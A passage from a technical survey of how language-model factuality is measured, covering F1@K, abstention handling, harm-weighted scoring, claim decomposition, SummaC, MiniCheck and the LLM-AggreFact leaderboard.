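Adding one more claim raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being supported exceeds *S*/(*T* + *K*), which is half the current score. At *K* = 32 the short answer scores 0.50, so adding a claim with a 30% chance of being supported would raise its expected score. Training a model to maximize this score would therefore reward some guesses that are more likely wrong than right. Once a response has passed *K*, an extra claim helps only if it is roughly as reliable as the rest.

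The effect is visible in published results. Song and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-3.5. The earlier version averaged about 16 sentences per response and scored 56.0. The later one averaged about 9 and scored 43.5, which they attribute to its shorter responses. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses *K* = 32 for questions drawn from Wikipedia. Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet tied at 58.5, although Haiku's precision was 65.2% and Sonnet's was 57.0%, because Sonnet made more supported claims. A reader who cares mostly about avoiding errors would prefer Haiku, but couldn't tell this from the combined score.

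Recall of this kind also penalizes brevity more than omission. Any supported claim counts toward *K*, so a response can leave out the fact the user needed and still get full marks for recall. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, where they used VeriScore to train a model. Rewarding precision alone made responses shorter and less detailed, while adding a reward for detail still allowed a model to score well with correct but irrelevant claims. Asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in their early experiments replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Chen and colleagues added a third reward, for which a language model compares each answer with one from the original model. The trained model's precision rose by an average of 23.1 points across six benchmarks, and its responses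 contained 23% more supported claims.

### Abstentions and responses without claims

An abstention contains no supported claims, so F1@K gives it zero, the same score as an answer in which every claim is false. FActScore leaves abstentions out of the average. Bang and colleagues also leave them out, but report the refusal rate next to the score.

These rules can rank the same models differently. Bang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 22.7% of the questions and scored 51.0 on the rest, while Mistral 7B refused almost none and scored 46.1. If refusals counted as zeros, Llama would fall to about 39.5 and Mistral would move ahead. They treat a refusal on these questions as a fault because the answers are on Wikipedia pages that the models had presumably seen in training. In another task, they ask about animals, products and businesses that don't exist, so refusing is the right response.

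OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that errors are worse than abstentions and that scoreboards based only on accuracy favor models that guess. F1@K has a similar problem because it gives no credit for declining a question the model would have answered with falsehoods. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen3-8B averaged 65.6 on five benchmarks scored with F1@K, while a version trained to abstain when unsure averaged 30.2. The drop doesn't show that the model became less accurate, because F1@K doesn't separate useful caution from needless refusal. Luo and colleagues instead trained the model to rate the reliability of its reasoning steps and leave doubtful material out of its answer. That version averaged 70.6, so omitting doubtful claims raised the F1@K score, while declining whole questions lowered it.

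Responses that have content but no verifiable claims raise a related problem. A short story would score zero, although it contains no factual errors. Song and colleagues found only 0.03 verifiable claims per sentence in responses to story prompts, compared with about two in biographies, and kept the stories out of their main comparison.

Chen and colleagues avoid dividing by zero by replacing precision with *S*/(*T* + 1), where *S* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the total number of claims. A response with no claims scores 0, a response with one supported claim out of one scores 0.50, and a response with ten out of ten scores 0.91. The formula therefore favors longer responses, even when every claim is supported.

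### Weighting claims by risk

VeriScore's filter is a crude form of weighting, in which a claim counts either fully or not at all. *VetScore* (August 2026) rejects hard filtering for veterinary answers, where unverifiable or uninformative claims are fairly rare and a filter might discard a dangerous one. It keeps every claim and weights each by the harm that could result if it were wrong and a vet acted on it. A language model rates this harm from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct harm to the patient), regardless of whether the claim is right.

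A separate step decides whether the excerpts cited in the answer support the claim. Let $v_i$ be 1 if they support claim *i* and 0 if they don't, and let $w_i$ be the claim's harm rating. The score is

$$1-\frac{\sum_i w_i^{\,p}\,(1-v_i)}{\sum_i w_i^{\,p}},\qquad p=2.426$$

With this exponent, one claim rated 5 weighs as much as claims rated 1, 2, 3 and 4 combined. Suppose an answer contains a drug dose rated 5 and three background details rated 1. The answer scores 0.06 if only the dose lacks support and 0.98 if only one of the details does. Equal weighting would give 0.75 in both cases.

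Weighting claims by harm depends on people agreeing about what is dangerous. Veterinary students, recent graduates and practicing vets rated 4,986 claims, with three people rating each one. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.62 on whether the excerpts supported a claim and only 0.46 on harm. The strongest judge models' harm rankings had correlations of up to 0.76 with the experts' combined ratings.

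The evidence that weighting improves the final score is mixed. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the best judge overall, scores for individual passages correlated with the experts' at 0.760 with harm weights and 0.770 without. Weighting helped only in a second version of the score, which adds up the unsupported harm in a passage without dividing by the total, where the correlation was 0.740 with weights and 0.666 without. The weights therefore seem more useful for finding passages with a lot of unsupported, risky advice than for ranking passages by the share that is supported. The expert scores also came from putting the experts' separate ratings into the same formula. No expert judged a passage as a whole, so the test can't show whether the formula matches a vet's overall view of how risky a passage is.

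*VetScore* does not address omissions, so an answer that gives a correct dose but leaves out a dangerous drug interaction loses no points.

### VeriFastScore's single pass

Checking claims one by one is slow. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFASTSCORE*, calculate that VeriScore needs about 60 calls to models or search engines for a typical response of 14 sentences and 23 claims: 14 to extract the claims, 23 to search for evidence and 23 to reach verdicts. This takes roughly 100 seconds.

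VeriFastScore searches for evidence before it extracts claims, using each sentence of the response as a query. It combines the results into one block of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) and gives it to a model together with the response. In a single pass, the model lists the verifiable claims and labels each one supported or unsupported. Rajendhran and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to do this by imitating VeriScore's output. The much larger GPT-4o, prompted without this training, did badly and extracted no claims in about 29% of cases.

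VeriFastScore is reportedly 6.6 times faster than VeriScore, although the reported average times, about 104 seconds for VeriScore and 23 for VeriFastScore, imply a factor of 4.5. Its scores for single responses correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80, and its averages for 12 models at 0.94. As with FActScore's estimator, the averages can be close even though many individual verdicts differ. Of the claims VeriScore found, VeriFastScore gave 66% the same label and 18% a different one, and it missed 15%.

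These figures measure how closely VeriFastScore imitates VeriScore, which makes mistakes of its own. Some of the differences between the two are improvements. Because VeriFastScore's model reads the whole response at once, it can write claims that are clearer on their own, such as one naming the story "Araby" where VeriScore had mentioned only "the protagonist". In other cases it joins unrelated clauses into a causal claim that isn't in the response.

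VeriFastScore also changes the formula. Rajendhran and colleagues write recall as min(1, *T*/*K*), which counts all claims, not only the supported ones. With *K* = 32, a response with 32 claims of which 8 are supported would score 0.25 under VeriScore's formula and 0.40 under theirs, because the 24 unsupported claims raise its recall. Scores from the two formulas are therefore not interchangeable, even when both are called F1@K.

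Chen and colleagues made VeriScore faster without merging its stages. They ran the stages in parallel on a pool of machines, which cut the time per response from two minutes to under five seconds. This needs far more hardware than one small model does.

### Error rates in system cards

AI companies also report factual error rates in system cards, the documents on safety and performance that they publish with new models. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, gives three figures for each model:

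| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |

A model can lower its error rate by saying less, so the last column helps in interpreting the other two. gpt-5-thinking made far fewer errors than o3 while giving nearly as many correct claims. Its figures work out to about one incorrect claim for every three responses, but fewer than one response in twenty had a major one, so most of the errors must have been minor or concentrated in a few responses.

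The choice of prompts and tools also changes the result. On the biography prompts from FActScore, OpenAI reported an average hallucination rate of 1.0% for a model with browsing enabled and 3.7% for the same model with browsing disabled.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) uses conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. It reports how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses the same two measures. Neither card's hallucination section includes a claim-level rate.

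OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update covering new versions of two models for ChatGPT, reports both the share of claims with a factual error and the share of responses with at least one. A language model with web access looks for the errors. The prompts come from three difficult sets: fact-heavy conversations, conversations in which users had flagged errors, and medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI warns that the rates do not represent everyday use. The text puts GPT-5.6 Sol's "factual error rates" roughly 60% below those of GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets, but OpenAI does not specify there whether these rates are per claim or per response.

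The text of these three hallucination sections omits much of what readers need to interpret the rates: how OpenAI defines a claim, how many claims each response contains, how abstentions are treated and how often the grader agrees with people. Without the number of claims, an improvement is hard to interpret. If a response has 2 errors among 20 claims, adding 20 correct claims halves its claim-level error rate without removing either error. In the same August document, OpenAI adjusts its scores on a health benchmark for response length, because long answers can raise them artificially, but it mentions no such adjustment for the factual error rates.

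The sections also don't explain what happens to a claim when the grader finds no evidence either way. In the sample of 320 claims that Song and colleagues had people check, the error rate would be 2.8% if only contradicted claims counted as errors and 45% if every unsupported claim did.

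## Does splitting text into smaller claims make checking more accurate?

Splitting a text before checking it has become routine, but researchers who tested whether it makes the verdicts more accurate have reached conflicting results.

*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) gives an example in which splitting isolates the unsupported part of a sentence. A language model summarized an interview by writing that some airlines consider weather and labor problems beyond their control, but that experts disagree. In the interview, the expert agrees with the airlines about weather but not about labor problems. The summary sentence contains four atomic facts, two about what airlines say and two about what experts dispute. Only the claim that experts disagree about weather is unsupported.

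If one of four facts in a sentence is wrong, checking each fact separately gives the sentence three quarters of the credit instead of none and shows an editor which part to fix. Splitting may also help with retrieval, because a search for one fact can find a passage that a search for the whole sentence would miss.

However, splitting requires more checks, which takes more computation and creates more chances for error. Tang and colleagues calculate that a FActScore biography of 110 to 150 words needs 130 to 205 checks, one for each pairing of a fact with a retrieved passage. A fact may also lose the context that made it true, or the splitting model may change its meaning.

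Splitting a sentence into smaller claims makes it possible to give partial credit and locate errors, provided that the verdicts on the claims are right. It takes experiments to tell whether those verdicts are right more often than a verdict on the whole sentence.

### When the verifier already has the evidence

Tang and colleagues combined ten datasets in which people had judged whether a document supports a claim, usually a sentence. They split each claim into atomic facts, typically two to four, and had a verifier check each fact against the same document. They counted a claim as supported only if all its facts were. They left out one dataset because its claims were already atomic.

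Tang and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a verifier accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. GPT-4 scored 75.3% on whole claims and 75.6% on split ones, while the cost of running it on the test set rose from $107 to $212. Of seven smaller models built for fact-checking, four gained up to 1.2 points and three lost up to 3.3. Splitting multiplied the time and cost by two to four, depending on the dataset. Tang and colleagues advise against splitting claims until it clearly improves accuracy.

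The rule that every part must pass may explain some of this. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of supported statements and wrongly accepts 30% of unsupported ones, whether they are long or short, and that its mistakes are independent. If it checks a correct sentence as four separate facts, it has a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of wrongly rejecting the sentence. If one of the four facts is false, the sentence passes with probability 0.30 × 0.95³, or 26%, only slightly below the 30% for checking the sentence whole. To wrongly reject only 5% of correct sentences, the verifier would have to wrongly reject no more than about 1.3% of supported facts. Splitting therefore helps only if it makes each check much easier.

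Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, found this kind of strictness with much newer models. They tested several splitting methods on short claims supplied with evidence. With their main model, Qwen3.5-397B, checking the whole claim gave an F1 of 86.2%, compared with 85.9% for the best splitting method, which was their own. With a smaller version of the model, the figures were 87.6% and 83.5%. The gap came mainly from supported claims that the splitting method rejected because one part failed the check.

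Both studies gave the verifier the relevant document, so neither could show whether splitting helps with retrieval. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that splitting may still be necessary to find evidence, even if it isn't necessary to judge that evidence.

### When each part has its own evidence

In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested how the evidence should be divided. They split 399 complex rumors posted on Twitter during five breaking news events into 1,169 parts. Annotators labeled each part as true, false or unverified and marked the sentences in news articles that justified the label. A language model, Qwen3-14B, then judged whole rumors as true or false. The table shows its macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores on the two classes.

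| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumor and its articles | 0.564 |
| The parts, with the same articles repeated for each | 0.581 |
| The parts, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |
| The parts and their human labels, with the same articles repeated | 0.587 |
| The parts and their human labels, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |

The best result is about 0.06 above the score for whole rumors, and it is the only clear gain in F1. It required both separate evidence and the human labels. With separate evidence alone, the model did slightly worse than on whole rumors. An automatic checker would have neither the labels nor the sentences people picked to justify them, so it would probably gain less.

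When Akhter and colleagues replaced the human labels with Qwen's own predictions, F1 was 0.596 with separate evidence and 0.434 with repeated articles. The first score varied too much between runs to establish an improvement over checking whole rumors, but the second shows that wrong verdicts on the parts can make the final judgment much worse. On two other datasets, they gave the model repeated evidence and no labels. F1 fell by 0.067 on general fact-checks and by a statistically insignificant 0.011 on claims about COVID-19.

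Results on numerical claims seem to conflict as well. For *QUANTEMP*, V, Anand and colleagues (2024) collected 15,514 claims involving numbers or dates from fact-checking organizations. In one condition, they searched for evidence using the claim itself and kept the three best snippets. In another, GPT-3.5 turned the claim into yes-or-no questions, and they kept the best snippet for each question, again three in total. A small classifier they had trained on such claims then used this material to label the claim true, false or conflicting.

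The questions raised macro-F1 from 52.5 to 57.1. The gain was largest for claims that compare quantities, where the score rose from 40.7 to 53.6. V and colleagues credit better retrieval, but the classifier also read the questions, which may have helped it directly. A different splitting method, which turns a claim into a series of steps to verify, reached only 53.4.

Chungkham and colleagues (2025), in *Think Right, Not More*, used the same dataset with a different kind of verifier. Llama 3.1 8B reasoned through each claim ten times, and a second model, trained for the purpose, chose the best attempt. Adding yes-or-no questions lowered macro-F1 from 53.2 to 51.8. When the majority verdict was used instead, adding the questions raised macro-F1 only from 46.2 to 46.4.

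Chungkham and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that some questions were about side issues and distracted the model from the main point, which also happened without the questions. In one case, the model had evidence that Kenyans abroad had sent home over 400 billion shillings in 2021. A second snippet gave an equivalent amount in dollars, and the model called the evidence conflicting. The second reason is that ten attempts at reasoning already cover different aspects of a claim, so splitting it adds little.

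The two results are compatible because the studies used questions differently. In V and colleagues' study, the questions changed which evidence the classifier saw, but it still gave a single verdict on the whole claim. Chungkham and colleagues describe retrieving three snippets for each claim, so their questions seem to have mainly changed how the model reasoned. Their verifier could also consider the parts of a claim without being prompted to, which a small classifier that reads the text once may not be able to do. Neither study varied these factors separately, and a loss of 1.5 points is small.

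### Restoring the context

A claim cut from its paragraph may no longer identify who or what it is about. Decontextualisation, rewriting a claim so that it can stand alone, is meant to fix this but can introduce errors. Suppose a response reads: "Marie Curie worked with her daughter Irène during the First World War. She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1935." The second sentence is true of Irène. If the rewriting model replaces "She" with "Marie Curie", whose chemistry prize came in 1911, it turns a true statement into a false one, and the checker counts the error against the response.

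A claim can also look supported because the search found evidence about someone else with the same surname. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) discusses a sentence that calls Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. A splitter might reduce this to "Miller has been described as an architect." A search could then find John Miller, who designs buildings, and the checker would mark the claim "supported", even though the sentence was about Trump's adviser Stephen Miller.

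It is hard to tell from a claim alone how much context it needs. "John Smith supports government regulations" seems clear, but if Smith was speaking about electric vehicles, a checker might find that he opposes regulating healthcare and reject the claim. A claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount and helped secure Bush's presidency is clear without naming the court, because only one court fits.

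Adding context to claims does not always make verdicts more accurate. When Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite claims this way in seven of their datasets, it changed between 11% and 57% of the claims in each. GPT-4's balanced accuracy as a verifier stayed at 75.3%, and none of the smaller models improved. Tang and colleagues suggest that the supplied document often makes clear what a claim refers to, but they still expect rewriting to matter when a system has to search for its own evidence.

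### How Claimify treats ambiguity

Metropolitansky and Larson's method, Claimify, sometimes extracts no claims from a sentence. A language model first checks whether the sentence contains verifiable content and removes anything that can't be verified. It then looks for two kinds of ambiguity. The first is unclear reference. In "They will update the policy next year", it may be unclear who "they" are, which policy is meant and which year. The second is grammar that allows two readings. For example, a sentence saying that AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B could mean that each company benefited in both areas or in only one.

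The model resolves an ambiguity only if readers of the question and surrounding text would probably agree on the interpretation. If the surrounding text says that Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces farms' water use, the sentence probably means one area for each company. If the text instead describes both companies as "environmental pioneers", Claimify labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts no claims from it, even if other parts are clear. This avoids checking a claim that the response may not contain, but any clear errors in the sentence also go unchecked.

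Claimify extracts claims from the remaining sentences and puts inferred context in brackets, so readers can see which words the model added, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]."

Metropolitansky and Larson evaluate extracted claims by three criteria:

- **Entailment:** if the source text is true, the claim must be true.
- **Coverage:** the claims should include all the verifiable information and leave out the rest.
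- **Decontextualisation:** missing context counts as a fault only if it affects the check. To find out, a model writes a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, and a checker searches for evidence on each version separately. The claim fails if the two verdicts differ. It also fails if both versions pass but the evidence for the shorter one does not support the fuller one, as with the two Millers.

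A test on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot compared four methods. About 99% of the claims from Claimify and from VeriScore met the entailment criterion, compared with 97% for SAFE and 89% for DnD, a method that splits and rewrites in one step. Coverage differed more. Claimify handled 88% of the pieces of information correctly, by including verifiable ones or leaving out unverifiable ones. VeriScore handled 65% correctly, mostly because it captured only 56% of the verifiable ones. DnD and SAFE captured far more of the verifiable information but also included most of the unverifiable information. With Google as the search engine, 80.6% of Claimify's claims passed the context test, compared with about 78% for the other methods.

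GPT-4o both extracted the claims and did most of the grading. The researchers agreed with 97% of its coverage labels in a sample of 80 sentences. The three criteria measure the quality of the claims, not whether a score based on those claims comes closer to human verdicts.

### How the size of the claims changes the score

Metropolitansky and Larson leave out a fourth criterion, that claims should be atomic, because splitting has no natural end. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can be split into one claim about each state, and the claim about California can be split further, down to "California exists". From the same answers, VeriScore extracted 7,420 claims and DnD extracted 27,717, so percentages from the two methods would have very different denominators.

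Liu and colleagues split a sentence in three ways. The sentence puts France's population at 64.5 million in 2026, not counting the overseas departments. VeriScore keeps it as one claim. RefChecker, a 2024 method, turns text into triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object. It makes three triples from this sentence, one each for the population, the year and the exclusion, and repeats the figure of 64.5 million in all of them. TriQua states the population once and attaches the year and the exclusion as qualifiers, which it counts separately.

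Now suppose that a single detail is wrong. The table shows the resulting precision if each verifier correctly identifies the error.

| Method | Units counted | Only the year is wrong | Only the population figure is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| RefChecker | 4 | 75% | 25% |
| TriQua | 4 | 75% | 75% |

All the verdicts behind these percentages are correct, so the differences come entirely from how each method divides the text. TriQua's score for the wrong population figure is generous because it gives credit for the year and the exclusion, even though the number they qualify is false.

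Finer splitting can also inflate a score by adding facts nobody would dispute. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, split the atomic fact "The String is a collection of poetry" further and got claims such as "String exists" and "String is a collection". Suppose a response makes ten informative claims and five are supported, so its precision is 50%. Adding ten trivial truths raises precision to 15 out of 20, or 75%, without correcting any of the unsupported claims. The trivial claims can come from the splitting model or from the response itself.

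In 2024 Jiang and colleagues proposed a filter called Core to prevent this. It runs between the splitter and the verifier and selects claims that are both unique and informative. A claim is unique if it doesn't repeat or follow from another selected claim. If "Kruger was a religious man" is selected, for example, "Kruger was a man" is left out. Core measures how informative a claim is by comparing it with generic statements such as "Kruger is a person" or "Kruger exists". The more easily a claim follows from these, the less informative it is.

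The filter also takes away some partial credit. If Kruger was not religious, the unfiltered list has one true claim and one false one, while the filtered list has only the false one. Losing credit for such a trivial claim seems fair. It is harsher when a long claim is wrong only in its year and the filter has kept it instead of the shorter, correct versions.

### Methods that adapt the splitting

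TriQua is designed to keep context while still allowing partial credit. Each fact has a core triple, such as (France, has population of, 64.5 million), plus any qualifiers it needs, such as a time or place. The verifier checks the triple and its qualifiers together, so it is clear which year the population figure refers to. The verifier marks any unsupported words, and only the triple or qualifier containing them loses credit. The score is the share of triples and qualifiers that are supported, after removing duplicates.

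Liu and colleagues compared this score with the human scores for 157 of the original ChatGPT biographies. With Qwen3.5-397B, TriQua's average error per biography was 8.2 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for RefChecker and 9.0 for VeriScore. TriQua also had the lowest error with the four other models they tried. Its error rose to 9.2 points when they scored each triple and its qualifiers as one unit, so most of its advantage came from counting the qualifiers separately. TriQua reproduced the human scores slightly better than the other methods, but the test doesn't establish which size of unit is best, because the human scores were themselves shares of atomic facts, which favors a method with units of a similar size.

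*ElementCheck* splits a sentence only if its structure looks complicated. A language model lists the pairs of connected entities in the sentence, and the program joins these pairs into a graph. If all the entities are connected and no two are more than three links apart, the verifier judges the sentence as a whole. Otherwise it checks each connection separately, with the full sentence as context. If it refutes any connection, the whole sentence counts as refuted. If the evidence leaves some connections undecided, the program groups them into a new claim, searches again and checks that claim.

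The second search accounts for much of the improvement. In a version of *ElementCheck* without the graph, using GPT-4o-mini, adding this search raised balanced accuracy from 55.3% to 70.5% and the share of unsupported sentences caught from 16% to 52%. Doubling the number of snippets in the first search slightly lowered balanced accuracy. V and colleagues similarly found that searches aimed at parts of a claim helped even when the amount of evidence stayed the same.

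The graph mainly saves work. It reduced the share of sentences that needed a second search from 59% to 21%, while balanced accuracy rose slightly, to 71.3%. For each response, the full method needed 26 model calls and 21 searches, compared with VeriScore's 45 and 34. The graph may not be essential, though. When the researchers instead chose the same share of sentences for finer checking at random, by length or by number of entities, each of these rules scored within a point of the graph.

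On 2,468 sentences that both methods covered, *ElementCheck* was no better than VeriScore at separating supported from unsupported sentences (73.8% and 74.4% balanced accuracy). It did better when the methods also had to distinguish contradicted sentences from those without enough evidence (57.1% against 51.8%). *ElementCheck* was therefore better only at identifying why a sentence lacked support, which a plain precision score does not measure.

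Lu and colleagues adjusted the size of claims to suit the verifier. They defined a claim's atomicity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of facts it contains, so a claim with one fact has atomicity 0 and a claim with four has atomicity 2. They measured a verifier's confidence as the gap between the probabilities it gives to "True" and "False". With retrieved evidence, Llama 3 8B was most confident about single facts, while a small model trained on FActScore's data was most confident about claims containing four.

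Dynamic decomposition trains a small network to choose whether to split a claim in two or leave it whole. The network is rewarded when splitting makes the verifier more confident, and the process repeats until the network leaves every claim whole. Across claims containing two or four facts, the method raised the verifier's confidence by an average of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also raised accuracy by an average of 0.12 on such claims from PerplexityAI.

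On ChatGPT's claims, greater confidence did not bring greater accuracy. For claims with four facts and retrieved evidence, the method had the highest confidence of the five tested but the lowest accuracy, 0.65 against 0.81 to 0.89 for the others. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference between the two sources to a weak verifier, for which ChatGPT's claims were harder to check. Confidence is a risky target anyway, because a verifier can assign high confidence to a trivial claim or a wrong verdict.

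### When to split

Splitting is most likely to improve verdicts when a search for the whole sentence misses evidence for part of it and each part can be searched for separately. It helps less when the verifier already has the right document and can read a complex sentence. Hu and colleagues, as cited by Lu and colleagues, found that weaker verifiers benefit more than stronger ones. The case for splitting every sentence in order to judge it therefore weakens as models improve.

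An evaluator who wants a single verdict per sentence can sensibly default to checking the whole sentence and splitting it only when the evidence leaves part of it undecided. Anyone who wants to give partial credit or identify which words are wrong has to split the sentence, even if this doesn't make checking more accurate. Comparing models on partial-credit scores requires using the same splitting method for all of them and counting the claims it produces for each model.

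## How are sentences and whole responses scored against a supplied document?

When a model summarizes a report or answers questions about a contract, the supplied document is the evidence, so a checker only has to test whether the response is faithful to it. Researchers still have to choose how much of the document and how much of the response to compare at a time. Early methods that worked compared a single sentence from the document with a single sentence from the response, while some current benchmarks give a judge the whole document and the whole response.

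### SummaC and the matrix of sentence pairs

Early attempts to check summaries with NLI models failed, although the models seem well suited to the task. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) cite one attempt with an accuracy of 52%, barely better than guessing. They blame the length of the input, because NLI models learn mostly from pairs of single sentences. In one of their examples, an NLI model processed a four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary together. It gave a probability of 0.91 that the document entailed the summary, although nothing in the document supported the summary's last sentence.

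SummaC compares the texts sentence by sentence. Suppose a document has three sentences and its summary has two. An NLI model estimates the probability that each document sentence entails each summary sentence, which gives a 3-by-2 matrix (the numbers here are invented):

| Document sentence | Summary: "Curie moved to Paris in 1891." | Summary: "Curie, who was born in Warsaw, won a Nobel Prize." |
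|---|---|---|
| "Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867." | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| "Curie moved to Paris in 1891 to study." | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| "Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903." | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| **Highest value** | **0.97** | **0.15** |

The simpler of SummaC's two versions, SummaC-ZS, takes the highest value in each column, which is the strongest support that any single document sentence gives. It then averages these values. If $E_{ij}$ is the probability that document sentence *i* entails summary sentence *j*, and the summary has *N* sentences, the score is

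$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max_i E_{ij}$$

Here that is (0.97 + 0.15) / 2, or 0.56. A summary counts as inconsistent if its score falls below a threshold.

The second summary sentence scores only 0.15 even though the document fully supports it, because it combines the first and third document sentences and neither entails it alone. The score would have been about the same if the document had never mentioned a Nobel Prize. Laban and colleagues tried to address this problem by comparing summaries with blocks of two neighboring document sentences, but balanced accuracy rose only from 72.1% to 72.5%. Two-sentence blocks wouldn't help in this example, because the two relevant sentences aren't next to each other.

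The second version, SummaC-Conv, uses every value in a column instead of only the highest. It counts how many values fall into each of 50 ranges, and a small trained layer turns the counts into a score for the sentence. On six collections of summaries with human labels, SummaC-Conv reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4%, compared with 72.1% for SummaC-ZS and 69.4% for the best earlier method.

Scoring sentence pairs instead of whole texts helped some NLI models more than others. With one model, SummaC-ZS's score rose from 56.4% on whole texts to 70.3% on sentence pairs. With Laban and colleagues' default, a stronger model, it was 72.1% on both. Splitting the document therefore makes up for a weakness in the NLI model that better training can also reduce.

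Long documents remain a problem for small models. Faujdar and Kadvani tested one on summaries of documents with a median length of 3,458 characters. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen hallucinated summary as more suspicious than a randomly chosen faithful one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUC was 0.567 when the model was given the first 800 characters of the document and 0.629 when it was given 1,600. At 3,200 characters it fell to 0.577, because many inputs were longer than the model was configured for. Comparing each summary sentence with each 800-character chunk, as SummaC does, raised AUC to 0.683 but needed about twenty times as many model calls.

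### How MiniCheck learns to combine sentences

MiniCheck is a small verifier that Tang and colleagues trained on artificial examples in which the evidence for a claim is spread over several sentences. They built one set of examples as follows:

1. GPT-3.5 splits a claim written by a person into atomic facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when read together.
3. GPT-4 writes a document containing the information from all these sentences. The claim and this document form a "supported" example.
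4. GPT-4 writes another document with one of the sentences left out. If a check confirms that the remaining information no longer supports the fact, the claim and the new document form an "unsupported" example.

For instance, the claim might be that Curie won a Nobel Prize before she turned 40. One sentence in the document gives her birth year, 1867, and another gives the year of the prize, 1903. Without the birth year, the document no longer supports the claim, although it still mentions Curie and her prize. A model can't tell the two versions apart by checking whether the words match.

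A second set starts from real documents. GPT-4 summarizes a passage in one sentence, and the researchers delete the passage's sentences one at a time to see which of the summary's facts are no longer supported. They also pair each summary with other passages from the same document, which may only partly support it.

The best version of MiniCheck in the original paper has 770 million parameters and was trained on 14,000 of these artificial examples and 21,000 from an existing NLI dataset. On LLM-AggreFact, the ten datasets that Tang and colleagues also used to test splitting, *MiniCheck* reports a balanced accuracy of 74.7% for this model, 75.3% for GPT-4, 67.9% for SummaC-ZS and 62.1% for SummaC-Conv. Running MiniCheck on the test set cost $0.24, compared with $107 for GPT-4. SummaC-Conv's earlier lead over SummaC-ZS may have depended on thresholds that Laban and colleagues tuned for each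 dataset, which Tang and colleagues did not do.

MiniCheck gives a verdict without an explanation, so it doesn't show which part of a sentence lacks support. Tang and colleagues also note that their datasets don't require a verifier to combine evidence from distant parts of a document or from several documents.

### Current results on LLM-AggreFact

LLM-AggreFact is now a public leaderboard. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* announced the benchmark's eleventh dataset, RAGTruth, which supplies 16,371 of the 29,320 test claims. The overall score weights each dataset equally, so RAGTruth counts no more than the smallest dataset, which has 358 claims.

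*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) lists the standings as of 15 November 2026. The top five were all decision models, a type released in 2026 that answers questions with probabilities instead of text. The table compares the first four with two older models, whose scores come from *HalluGuard* (2025). MiniCheck-7B is a larger successor to the original MiniCheck.

| Model | Balanced accuracy |
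|---|---|
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5% |
| Clef | 79.0% |
| Decider v1.2 | 78.7% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 77.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.2% |

The leader is only about two points ahead of MiniCheck-7B, a 2024 model. Hobbs and Hinson's own system, which combines three models and accepts a contradiction only if two of them agree, also scored 79.5%. Its 95% confidence interval is 78.5% to 80.5%, so the ranking of the top few systems means little.

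Models with similar average scores can differ widely on individual datasets. On one set of news summaries, Hobbs and Hinson's system scored 76.5% and nimble-v4-max 67.6%. On claims from Wikipedia with cited sources, nimble-v4-max led by 87.1% to 81.9%. On ExpertQA, which contains answers to questions written by experts, the six highest-ranked models all scored between 59.0% and 60.6%, little or no better than GPT-4's 59.2% in 2024. *FaithLens* (2025) cites an estimate that 6.6% of the examples in this collection and another are mislabeled, which may lower scores.

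Even a model with a leading score makes many mistakes. Hobbs and Hinson tested two decision models separately, and each accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. In a text where nine out of ten claims are supported, such a model would wrongly flag about ten supported claims for every seven unsupported ones it caught.

A good score on LLM-AggreFact also doesn't guarantee good results on other kinds of text. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a model with one billion parameters to write a short explanation before its verdict. It scored 78.1% on LLM-AggreFact, compared with 57.5% when they trained it to give only the verdict. Its training examples came from the benchmark's development set, which probably helped. On scientific claims, it scored 64.7%, while MiniCheck-7B scored 50.0%, which is no better than guessing. On claims that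 required arithmetic, the two models scored 52.2% and 51.3%, both close to chance.

### HallDetect and several sizes of text

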